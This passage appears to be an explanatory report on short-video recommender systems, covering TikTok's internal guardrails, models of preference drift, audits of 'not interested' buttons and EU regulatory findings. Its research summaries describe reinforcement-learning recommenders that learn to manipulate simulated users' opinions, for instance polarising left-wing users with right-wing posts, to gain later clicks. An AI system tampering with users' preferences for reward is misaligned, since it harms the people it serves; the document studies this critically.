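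Court documents confirm that TikTok used such guardrails. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, senior managers in 2021 were willing to let a new screen-time dashboard reduce minors' time on the app, but by no more than 5%. The dashboard's planners expected no significant effect because it only made people aware of their use, and they found none among minors. TikTok set the 10% threshold for its 2023 daily limit. These rules also meant the company was prepared to accept some loss of viewing.

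TikTok also measured engagement when it changed its feed for safety reasons. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on a 2021 change meant to stop the algorithm from flooding users with harmful content. TikTok kept 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to learn whether the safer feed was less "sticky". The other 90% received the change, so this case does not show that TikTok rejected a safety feature.

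There is evidence that TikTok executives turned down stronger measures. The Massachusetts complaint alleges that the company's wellbeing team recommended a feed without personalisation to reduce compulsive use, and that Chew blocked it because of its "negative business impact". TikTok also decided against a mandatory 15-minute break. When it planned a button for resetting recommendations, a manager asked staff how to add friction that might limit its use. Stricter controls were technically possible, since ByteDance's Douyin restricts some minors to 40 minutes a day and may insert a five-second pause between videos after long use.

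Neither the dashboard nor the 60-minute prompt came close to its guardrail in the tests that the states describe, so the guardrails did not screen out a more effective version of either during testing. They may have had an effect earlier, if designers who knew about them avoided proposing anything stronger. The test results can't show whether this happened, because they cover only the designs that were built.

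## Whether the system changes what people want, or only the data it learns from

Limits and reminders can help only someone who still wants to stop. A recommender system could fail to detect that wish, or it could weaken it. Suppose that six months after the lunchtime user closed the app in annoyance, she watches for an hour every evening and no longer presses "not interested" on anything. She may still wish she watched less, but the system has learned which videos keep her watching. Or months of viewing may have changed her so that she no longer minds. Her log could look the same in both cases. The company could find out that she still minds by asking her, but if she has stopped minding, her answer would reflect the feed's effect on her.

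### A model of drifting interest

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interests change each time she responds. Her interest in item a at round t is a number μₜ(a), positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. An item can be a single video or a whole topic. In the simulated version, she clicks on a recommended item with probability σ(μₜ(a)), where σ is the function that converted numbers to probabilities in the earlier toy model. Her interest in the item then rises by δ if she clicks and falls by δ if she doesn't.

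In a video feed, finishing a video can count as a click. Suppose two users both start with an interest of 0.4 in car-park arguments, and δ is 0.2.

| Video | User A | A's interest afterwards | A's chance of finishing the next | User B | B's interest afterwards | B's chance of finishing the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.4 | 60% | | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | finishes | 0.6 | 65% | skips | 0.2 | 55% |
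| 2 | finishes | 0.8 | 69% | skips | 0.0 | 50% |
| 3 | skips | 0.6 | 65% | finishes | 0.2 | 55% |
| 4 | finishes | 0.8 | 69% | skips | 0.0 | 50% |
| 5 | finishes | 1.0 | 73% | skips | −0.2 | 45% |

The users started with the same taste, and their tastes came to differ by chance. The gap now tends to widen, because the expected change per video is δ(2σ(μ) − 1), or about +0.09 for user A and −0.02 for user B. In the earlier cooking and travel example, the user's tastes stayed equal and only the system's estimates went wrong. Here the users' tastes would diverge even if the system estimated them perfectly.

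Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they move without limit from where they began. They measure the distance across all items as

‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √( Σₐ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))² )

Let ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ be the distance between a user's interests at time t and their initial interests. Interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, this distance eventually exceeds any given level, even if it later falls back (lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞). They are strongly degenerate if, with probability 1, the distance eventually stays above any given level (lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞).

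Weak degeneracy requires the system to keep showing the item indefinitely. It also requires a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy follows if each step is also limited in size and interest at the extremes moves further out on average by at least a fixed amount. The rule in the example meets all these conditions.

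Weak degeneracy alone is easy to satisfy. If the rule were reversed, so that finishing a video lowered the user's interest and skipping one restored it, as with a topic she tires of, her interest would keep returning towards zero. It would still count as weakly degenerate because, given unlimited time, a long enough run of luck would carry it past any level before it returned.

The system affects how fast interests drift. Jiang and colleagues simulated 5,000 rounds with 100 items and five recommendations per round. Interests drifted slowest when the system chose at random, faster when it learned from responses, and fastest when it knew the user's current interests exactly. When the system had to learn, continual exploration and a steadily growing pool of items slowed the drift and could stop it, because no single item then came up often enough to sustain it. Video apps constantly gain new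 videos, but they don't gain new topics at the same rate, so a user can keep seeing new videos on the same topic, such as arguments in car parks.

### Why a longer horizon changes the incentive

Tastes drift in this model whether or not the system gains from it. Suppose a user watches a kitchen video for 20 seconds and her tastes don't change. She watches an argument video for only 15 seconds, but it gives her a taste for arguments, so she watches each later one for 25. A system rewarded only for the next response picks the kitchen video. Over ten videos, she would watch kitchen videos for 200 seconds and argument videos for 15 + 9 × 25 = 240, so a system rewarded for total watch time gains by changing her tastes. Kuaishou's RLUR shows that companies already optimise over long horizons, although its published tests did not measure whether anyone's tastes changed.

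Rewarding a system only for the next response does not always remove its incentive to change the data it later receives. This incentive can stay hidden, meaning that it exists but the algorithm doesn't learn to act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines whether a change in the training method could reveal it.

In one of their tests, a learner chooses each round whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in that round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner trained only on the current round's reward should never cooperate, and simple learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best 20% periodically replace the worst 20%. A learner that always cooperates scores 0 per round, while one that never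 does scores −½, so the selection favoured cooperators. With large populations, learners often cooperated, even though each was still trained only on the current round's reward. One standard method, Q-learning, also kept cooperating in three of five runs without this selection.

Krueger and colleagues next built a toy news recommender. Showing an article always increased a simulated user's interest in its topic, and how often users came back depended on how well the top article suited them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the system's predictions more accurate. It also changed users' interests more, and made both their interests and the mix of users change faster. Among systems with more than 60% accuracy, it caused larger shifts than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

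The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefited another. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender. They had built the shifts in interest into the simulation, so the result concerns how training can amplify such shifts. Real readers may not change in this way. A company that tests several versions of a feed for months and keeps the one with the best retention makes a similar selection, and so could favour a version that changes users, even if every model in that version predicts only the next response.

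### Tampering with simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines systems explicitly designed to plan ahead. It defines user tampering as a system manipulating users' opinions through its recommendations to gain more engagement later. Its causal diagram shows two ways a recommendation can affect the system's reward. The recommendation can act through the user's recorded response, as the designers intend. It can also change the user's opinions, which the system doesn't observe, and so affect later responses and rewards. A system exploits tampering if it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't change opinions.

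Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard algorithm would do this by simulating five users, who each received 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a 75% chance.

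With the two left-wing users, the system spent most of the first quarter of the posts finding out what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, but which strengthened their preference for left-wing posts and so led to more clicks later. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 40% to 75%, the system would lose 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks while showing them and gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 over the remaining 15 posts. The system tampered with the preferences of every user except the centrist to get more clicks.

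The researchers assumed the polarising effect, basing it loosely on research into social media. They also chose an algorithm that is proven to find the best strategy in a problem this small. A real feed has far more videos, noisier responses and users who may not react as assumed, so the system might never find a form of manipulation that would increase its reward.

### Penalising a change in tastes

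A company could try to predict such changes before releasing a new system, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their method trains a model on past recommendations and choices to learn how users' tastes change, then simulates the same users under the new system. It compares the simulated tastes with two baselines that Carroll and colleagues treat as safe: the tastes users started with and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

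They then add the baselines to the objective. If xₜ is the item a user chooses, uₜ her current tastes, u₀ her original tastes and nₜ her tastes under random recommendations, the penalised system maximises

xₜ·uₜ + xₜ·u₀ + xₜ·nₜ

Each product measures how well the item fits one set of tastes. The first term is ordinary engagement. The other two fall if the system leads her to items she would not have valued without its influence. The table gives totals over ten recommendations, averaged across 1,000 simulated runs.

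| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Next response only, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users gained nothing from what they chose, judged by their original tastes. With the penalty, they did gain by that measure, but engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight. A company would probably disagree, since Kuaishou has released changes that raised viewing by less than 0.1%. The system that considered only the next response also changed users' tastes, though less, which fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that tastes can drift even when the system has no incentive to change them.

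The size of these effects depends on the simulation. Carroll and colleagues made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so that a system could gain by moving people towards those tastes. They acknowledge that not every real setting rewards manipulation. The choice of baseline is also debatable, because the penalty applies even when a feed leads someone to love cooking and she is glad of it.

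In the simulations by these three groups, users have no wish to watch less that the system could weaken. The recommendations change which topics users like, whereas a wish to watch less concerns the whole feed. The economic model of addiction that researchers have applied to short video comes closer to representing a change in that wish, because in it heavy past use raises the benefit of using more.

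### Boredom and users who resist

People also tire of what they see. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* illustrates this with a user whose attention span halves after each video and then grows by the video's quality. Her watch time is her attention span multiplied by the video's quality. If her span starts at 4 and every video has a quality of 1, her watch times are 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and they continue to fall towards 2. A system that did not account for boredom would rate the later videos as suiting her less, although all of them were equally good.

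In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) assume that a user's tastes move towards videos she likes and away from those she dislikes, so showing her the same kind of video repeatedly pushes her to one extreme or the other. This is the reverse of boredom, which they describe as a negative feedback loop because more of a topic leads to less interest in it. They prove that a system can still keep her tastes roughly where they began if those tastes are known and the stock of videos is varied enough. For example, a taste midway between kitchen renovations and woodworking would stay there on average if the feed showed her both equally often.

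A user can also resist. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who cut their consumption when they notice that they are changing. An opinion or taste x lies between −1 and 1 and starts at x₀. When the user clicks on a recommendation u, her taste becomes

αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

and when she ignores it, her taste becomes (αx₀ + βx)/(α + β), which contains no u. Suppose she mildly dislikes arguments, at −0.4, while the feed keeps recommending them at 0.8, and let α be 0.3 and β 0.2. If she always clicks, her taste settles at 0.35, so she comes to like them. If she then ignores the next three recommendations, it falls to −0.10, −0.28 and −0.35.

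A user who gradually stops clicking altogether eventually returns to her original taste. If she instead cuts back only when her taste has moved further than she is willing to accept, it stays within that limit in the long run and she can keep using the app. A follow-up paper, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), models clicking as random and adds the influence of friends. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions stay far enough from her original taste, her probability of clicking falls towards zero. Recommendations she ignores can still influence her through her friends. Whether she is better off cutting back depends on how much she values preserving her taste relative to enjoying the content.

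These results come from theory and numerical experiments. They also assume that the user remembers her original taste, notices the change and drifts back once she stops clicking, and resistance succeeds because of these assumptions. In a feed that starts each video automatically, she has to see at least part of a recommendation before she can ignore it. If the feed has weakened her wish to watch less, she may no longer see any change to resist.

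### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment with real users on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 am and 5 am for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 of the rest.

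About 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. During the campaign week, the treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 am and 5 am, and 2.18% more time on it overall. For a typical user, who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, the overall increase is a little over two minutes a day. These averages include users who never received a reminder. For users who received one only because of the boost, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93%. That is a very large effect for one clip of under 30 seconds, and the estimate assumes that the boost affected people only by putting a reminder in their feeds.

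The increase outlasted the campaign. Overall use remained about 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what they call forced exploration. Before the campaign, the system may have shown some users too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. On this account, the boosted bedtime reminders put a celebrity in front of them, and their responses gave the system new data. It used that data to recommend related videos, which kept them up even after the reminders had stopped.

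The changes in the feed fit this explanation. During the campaign week, games made up about 4.07% of the treated group's recommendations, compared with 3.92% of the control group's. The treated group's feed also had a larger share of anime and celebrity entertainment and a smaller share of videos about books. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign. Most of these shifts persisted over the next eight weeks.

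To separate the system's behaviour from the users', Luo and colleagues split viewing into two factors:

videos played = videos recommended × share of those that users played

Both factors changed. The treated users played a larger share of recommended videos in almost every category, and these increases were not clearly related to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. They acknowledge that the celebrities might instead have made people keener on the platform in general, but think this is less likely, because time spent on live streams in the same app did not rise and the boost affected at most one of about 400 videos a day.

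The experiment gives strong evidence that a brief change in exposure altered both viewing and recommendations for weeks, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers observed the system's recommendations but not its internal updates, and they didn't ask users whether they had wanted to sleep earlier. If the reminders had given people a new taste for celebrities, the feed would have changed in much the same way. Part of the shift could also be due to the time of day, if people watch more games and anime at night. A late-night habit could have kept people on the app while the system adjusted the topics. The findings therefore favour changed data over changed preferences as the explanation, but they don't rule out either.

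### Telling changed people from changed data

If a user finishes 50% of her cooking videos in March and 60% in June, she may have come to like cooking more, or the system may have found better cooking videos. She may also be finishing more of them on purpose to steer the feed, a habit that Cen and colleagues found among music listeners.

The same doubt applies to evidence that seems to be about people alone. In the American experiment, participants whom Allcott and colleagues had paid to cut back still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which the economists attributed to a weaker habit. But they had also given the feeds less data for three weeks, so the feeds may have become slightly worse at keeping their attention. Audits with scripted accounts avoid this ambiguity. A script has no tastes, so any drift in its feed must come from the system, but for the same reason these audits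 can't show whether people's tastes change.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by controlling what the system learns from as well as what people see. In the sleep-reminder campaign, the platform could have split the users who received a reminder into two groups and let the system learn from only one group's responses. Each group would have needed its own comparison group without reminders. If late-night viewing rose only in the group the system learned from, changed data would have started the increase. If it rose equally in both groups, the reminders would have changed the users directly.

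Even if people first watch more because the system's data changed, the extra viewing could later change what they want. To detect that, the platform would have to delete what the system learned during the experiment, return everyone to the same feed and show all groups the same random videos. If one group still finished more of them, its members' tastes or habits had probably changed. The test should use few videos, because in Dean and Morgenstern's model every video that reveals a preference also changes it.

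Large platforms could run experiments of this size. *KuaiRand* showed that Kuaishou can insert random videos into an ordinary feed, and *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week test in which Netflix promoted different kinds of titles to eight groups of about a million users each. Neither study measured whether people's wishes had changed. To measure that, researchers would have to ask users both before and after the experiment how much they want to watch. If they asked only afterwards, they could not distinguish a feed that had made people stop wanting to watch less from one that had satisfied them.

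## What audits of TikTok and YouTube found

Experiments like these need the platform's cooperation. Outside researchers can study only what a feed shows, which they record in two main ways.

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers write scripts that operate user accounts and log every video each account receives. Suppose the lunchtime user were a script, and a second script behaved the same way on an identical account. Both watch the same car-park arguments, but only one presses "not interested". If the researchers repeat this several times, and each time arguments become rarer only in that account's feed, pressing the button must be the cause. The real user can't make this comparison because she has only one feed.

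In a data-donation study, people download the records that a platform holds about them and give them to researchers, as 100 TikTok users did for Masood and colleagues. These records show what real people received, with their changing moods and competing interests. They are weaker evidence about causes, because users chose for themselves whether to press the button. If someone saw fewer arguments after pressing it, the reason may be that she was already tiring of them and skipping them.

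### Cloned accounts on TikTok

In May 2026, Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University published an audit based on such twins. Earlier audits had mostly used TikTok's website, although about two thirds of its traffic comes from mobile devices. Kaplan's team instead ran the Android app on simulated phones.

The TikTok app reports to the company's servers which videos an account watched and which it skipped. The researchers recorded these reports, altered them to look like they came from a new account, and sent them again. This gave the new account the old one's history, although it had played no videos. To check the method, they cloned one account four times and requested the next 200 videos for each without reporting any viewing. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three accounts with no history.

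The audit had three phases of 200 videos each and covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. In the first phase, an account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through the For You feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the others within two seconds. Videos on the account's topic made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and for betting, and 38% for fitness. For accounts that skipped everything, 8.5% of the videos were about cooking and 1.5% were about each of the other two topics.

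In the second phase, clones of these accounts signalled that they had lost interest. Some skipped every video. Others watched each video on the topic and then pressed "not interested", which TikTok shows in the share menu or after a long press on the screen. An initial test with cooking also included clones that kept watching. There were two accounts of each kind, so each row of the table covers 400 videos.

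| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos received | Share of feed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 64 | 16% |
| Watched, then pressed "not interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

Feeds vary by chance, so Kaplan and colleagues used a standard test for the difference between two shares:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, p is the share in both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of videos. For skipping and pressing, z is 0.1125/0.0216, or about 5.2, which is above the 2.58 threshold for significance at the 99% level the researchers chose. The accounts that pressed the button had so few cooking videos left that their feeds no longer differed significantly from an unpersonalised feed.

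These accounts had watched the cooking videos before rejecting them, so TikTok received both a long watch time and a rejection for each one. Cooking videos still became less common in their feeds. Rejecting the videos therefore outweighed watching them, at least in this test.

A user might still conclude that the button had failed. At 332 videos a day, the average in Masood and colleagues' data, a share of 4.75% means about 16 cooking videos daily. Kaplan and colleagues similarly explain users' complaints that the button doesn't work by noting that an effect can be statistically clear but smaller than people expect. Their scripts were also unusually persistent, because they rejected every video they recognised as being on the topic.

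The main experiment ran the procedure five times for each of three topics. Skipping and pressing both reduced how often the topic appeared over time. Pressing left significantly fewer videos on the topic than skipping did in ten of the fifteen runs, and the two worked about equally well in the other five.

### When the accounts started watching again

In the third phase, half the accounts went back to watching their old topic, while their twins kept skipping it or pressing the button. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

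| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing "not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The same log could come from a feed that overrode a stated wish or one that followed a renewed interest. Someone who rejects every betting video for days may be trying to stop gambling, and she would want the system to remember that on the evening she gives in and watches one. But a user who once rejected recipe videos and has gone back to watching them might reasonably be annoyed if the feed still withheld them because of the old request.

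The second reading is easier to satisfy than the word "relapse" suggests. A relapse is defined by comparison with a twin account that was still rejecting the topic, so any feed that responds to behaviour should show some gap between the two. The gap also doesn't have to be large in practical terms. If the twin received 10 videos on the topic out of 200, the other account would need only 25, or 12.5% of its feed, to count as relapsed. The researchers describe some feeds as dominated by the old topic, but the tally alone doesn't distinguish a full return from a partial one.

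Relapses were less common after pressing (5 of 15 runs) than after skipping (11 of 15). The system may still have been giving the press some weight. But pressing also left fewer videos on the topic in the feed, and an account can signal renewed interest only in videos it receives. In 200 videos, a script receives about 32 on cooking if the topic makes up 16% of the feed, and nine or ten if it makes up 4.75%. The topic could therefore return more slowly after pressing even if the system no longer gave the press any weight.

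Two more kinds of account would have helped. One would stop pressing the button without going back to watching, which would show whether the effect of a request fades by itself. The other would be new to the topic and start watching it when the relapsing account resumed. If the topic grew equally fast in both feeds from the same starting level, the earlier presses would have had no lasting effect.

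The experiment shows that TikTok's button does not permanently exclude a topic. It is weaker evidence that the feed ignores the button, since two thirds of the runs showed no significant relapse after the script pressed it. The scripts also never started watching a new topic. A real user who rejected cooking videos would probably watch something else instead, and the new topic might displace the old one.

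### Two older tests of YouTube's buttons

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in 2022. Its researchers, Ricks and McCrosky, gave volunteers a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommended video. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, chosen at random for each person. In a comparison group, the click sent nothing to YouTube.

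The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. The most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of these recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. If 20 in every 1,000 recommendations in the comparison group resembled something the user had rejected, "Don't recommend channel" would have reduced that number to about 11, and "Not interested" to about 18.

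A sock-puppet audit by Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan, using data from August 2022, produced almost the opposite ranking. Each script watched 40 videos on one of four subjects: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the American political left or the political right. It then repeatedly used one method to try to clear that subject from its recommendations, such as disliking videos, deleting them from the watch history or pressing "Not interested". Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the subject's recommendations from the homepage.

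The number of presses could account for much of the gap between the two studies. If each press removed 11% of the remaining similar videos, one press would leave 89% of them, but 18 presses would leave 0.89¹⁸, or about 12%, which is what remained in the Michigan audit. The studies measured different things, so the match is partly luck, but it shows how a script that presses a button repeatedly can have a large effect even if a single press seems to do little.

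Unlike the scripts, Mozilla's volunteers could also keep watching videos like the ones they had rejected. The ranking of the buttons probably depends on how each study defined an unwanted video. Liu and colleagues counted videos from a list of channels on a subject, so blocking one channel left the others. Mozilla looked for videos that resembled a particular rejected one, and the closest matches may often have come from the same channel.

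The Michigan result also resembles the one from TikTok. In both sock-puppet audits, persistently pressing the feedback button removed more than 80% of the videos on a topic, although the studies covered different platforms and used different baselines. The method seems to affect the results at least as much as the platform does.

In a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, Liu and colleagues found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 82.8% (a little under half of all respondents) had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. They rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5 and thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better, which matches Mozilla's result but not the audit's. Mozilla's participants said that getting results took sustained time and effort.

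Both studies tested YouTube as it was more than four years ago, and mainly its pages of thumbnails, where people choose what to open. None of the methods in the Michigan audit significantly reduced a topic's presence in the recommendations beside a video that was already playing. Neither study shows how YouTube Shorts responds today.

### How far a feed narrows

If watching brings more of the same, a feed could end up showing nothing else. For *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), Amnesty International set up three TikTok accounts in France for fictional 13-year-olds. Researchers watched videos about sadness and mental health when they came up. Within 15 to 20 minutes, nearly all the videos in the three feeds were about mental health, and up to half were depressive. Three accounts are too few to establish how often this happens to real teenagers.

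A larger audit found that narrowing depends heavily on the topic. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 scripted accounts on TikTok's website through US internet connections. Most used the For You feed for up to an hour a day over 15 days. They watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched their assigned interests, and skipped the others.

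The first 32 accounts began by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 videos on a divisive subject. Soon about 70% of the videos in their feeds matched one of these interests, but almost all of those were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the divisive subject after three days made little difference.

Another 32 accounts started with only the divisive subject but still watched any cooking video that appeared. The table shows how many videos on the starting subject they then received.

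| Starting subject (eight accounts each) | Videos received on that subject |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

In the politics accounts, politics grew to between 60% and 80% of the feed and stayed there, apart from two short periods when most videos were unrelated. In the other accounts, cooking gradually took over the feed. Pecher and colleagues found that the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics were about equally popular, so popularity alone doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that TikTok may treat subjects prone to misinformation differently.

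Climate videos disappeared from the climate accounts' feeds even though the accounts had watched, liked and bookmarked such videos and had never pressed "not interested". If a real user had pressed the button on a climate video at the start, she would probably have thought that was why the videos disappeared. A test of the button therefore needs a comparison account that doesn't press it, as Kaplan and colleagues' audit had.

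A feed can also narrow within a subject. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues ran four accounts that watched left-wing and right-wing videos without preferring either. By their measure, the left-wing share of political videos with a clear side rose from about 85% at the start to 90% at the end. They caution that this may partly reflect events in the United States at the time. Accounts that watched only left-wing or only right-wing videos mostly received more of the same kind.

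Real feeds seem to be more mixed. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere and colleagues used donated histories to separate videos that followed an interest the user had already shown from videos that explored beyond it. They estimated that between a third and a half of the first thousand videos followed known interests. Real people have more interests than a script does, don't bookmark everything they like, and sometimes watch things for no particular reason. The scripts' figure of 70% to 80% therefore probably reflects what TikTok can do with a very consistent user, rather than what most people see.

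### The European Commission's findings of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission addressed both complaints, that TikTok's feed narrows and that its controls don't undo the narrowing. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes" in which interacting with videos about sadness, isolation or body image brings more of them. The Commission preliminarily found, under the Digital Services Act, that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor took effective measures against it. These findings are separate from the February ones on addictive design.

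The Commission's criticism of the "not interested" button is that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's "choice to see less of certain content", according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials also told journalists that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

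This seems to conflict with the cooking test, in which pressing the button outweighed watching the video. Both findings could be right, because the scripts pressed the button on every cooking video they recognised, whereas a worried teenager might press it twice and then watch twenty similar videos to the end. The Commission was also concerned with sadness and body image, which Kaplan and colleagues did not test directly. TikTok's response may vary by subject, as the results for the climate and politics accounts suggest.

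The Commission hasn't yet published enough evidence for outsiders to settle the matter. Its investigators obtained internal TikTok documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. But officials told Martin that they keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The Commission has published its conclusion about the button, but not the size of the effect or the number of presses the conclusion is based on.

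In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined TikTok's 2025 risk assessment and found that the company measures how many people adopt its user controls, but not what effect the controls have. TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is meant to break up runs of similar videos that are harmless individually but may become a problem in quantity. The company rates the remaining risk as medium and cites removals of videos that broke its rules as support. Those figures don't measure the effect of dispersion, which applies to videos that are allowed to stay.

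The Commission considers that TikTok should:

- rely more on the preferences users state explicitly
- stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations
- make the controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

A feed detects a skip mainly from the short viewing time, and skipping roughly halved the share of cooking videos in the Northeastern test. If TikTok ignored viewing time entirely, people who never find the button would lose a control they now use without thinking. They would also no longer get more of something merely because they had lingered on it.

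TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026). European law already requires TikTok to offer an unpersonalised feed, but an official told Politico that only 0.2% of its users choose it, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026).

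As of 24 November 2026, the findings were still preliminary, and the Commission had not fined TikTok in this case or in any of the four others Politico counts. TikTok can inspect the file, reply in writing and offer changes the Commission might accept in place of a penalty. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Why these audits say little about time

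All these tests count what a feed shows. None of them measures whether asking for less of a topic changes how long a person stays, and scripted accounts can't measure it, because a script doesn't get bored or lose track of time. The researchers decided in advance when the scripts would stop, which was after 200 videos in each phase of the Northeastern audit and after about an hour a day in the audit of divisive subjects.

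In the earlier example, the user's average session grew from about 23 videos to about 33 when her feed replaced all her argument videos with ones she liked better. Auditors would correctly report that the button had removed the topic from her feed, but they would miss the longer sessions and so would not detect that the system had absorbed her request.

Donated histories do record time. Zannettou and colleagues (2024) studied histories from 347 TikTok users and found that average daily use rose the longer people had been on the platform. Better recommendations could explain this, but so could a growing habit or a change in free time, and the histories alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

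Mozilla's method comes closer to what is needed because it randomly assigned real users to groups. If its extension had also recorded total viewing, it could have shown whether people whose button presses were sent to YouTube later watched for more or less time than people whose presses weren't sent. Researchers can't easily add such a button to TikTok's phone app.

The platforms can run such tests themselves, and the Kuaishou and Google experiments with negative feedback recorded use as well as complaints. For TikTok, the closest example is the 2021 test that Stanciuc describes, which compared engagement with and without a safety change. According to Martin, the users who did not receive the change included a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022, after his feed had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide. American senators have demanded answers from the company. The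 test measured real people's use of the app, but TikTok decided who received the safer feed. Because users had not requested the change, the test does not show what happens to someone's viewing time after she asks to see less.

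## Ways to give users' stated wishes more weight

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, and a company could do that at several points in its system. If a user wants to see fewer arguments, the company can change how it scores each video. A wish to stop after half an hour concerns the whole session, so the company has to change the total that the system tries to maximise. Most methods that researchers have tested change the scores.

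### Ranking by what users say they want

The most direct method is to ask people about each item and put the ones they want first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tried this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, then built a stated-preference feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets.

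Participants valued tweets in the engagement feed only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). They valued the engagement feed's political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Its tweets were also 0.47 standard deviations angrier and 0.24 more hostile towards the reader's political opponents. The stated-preference feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed.

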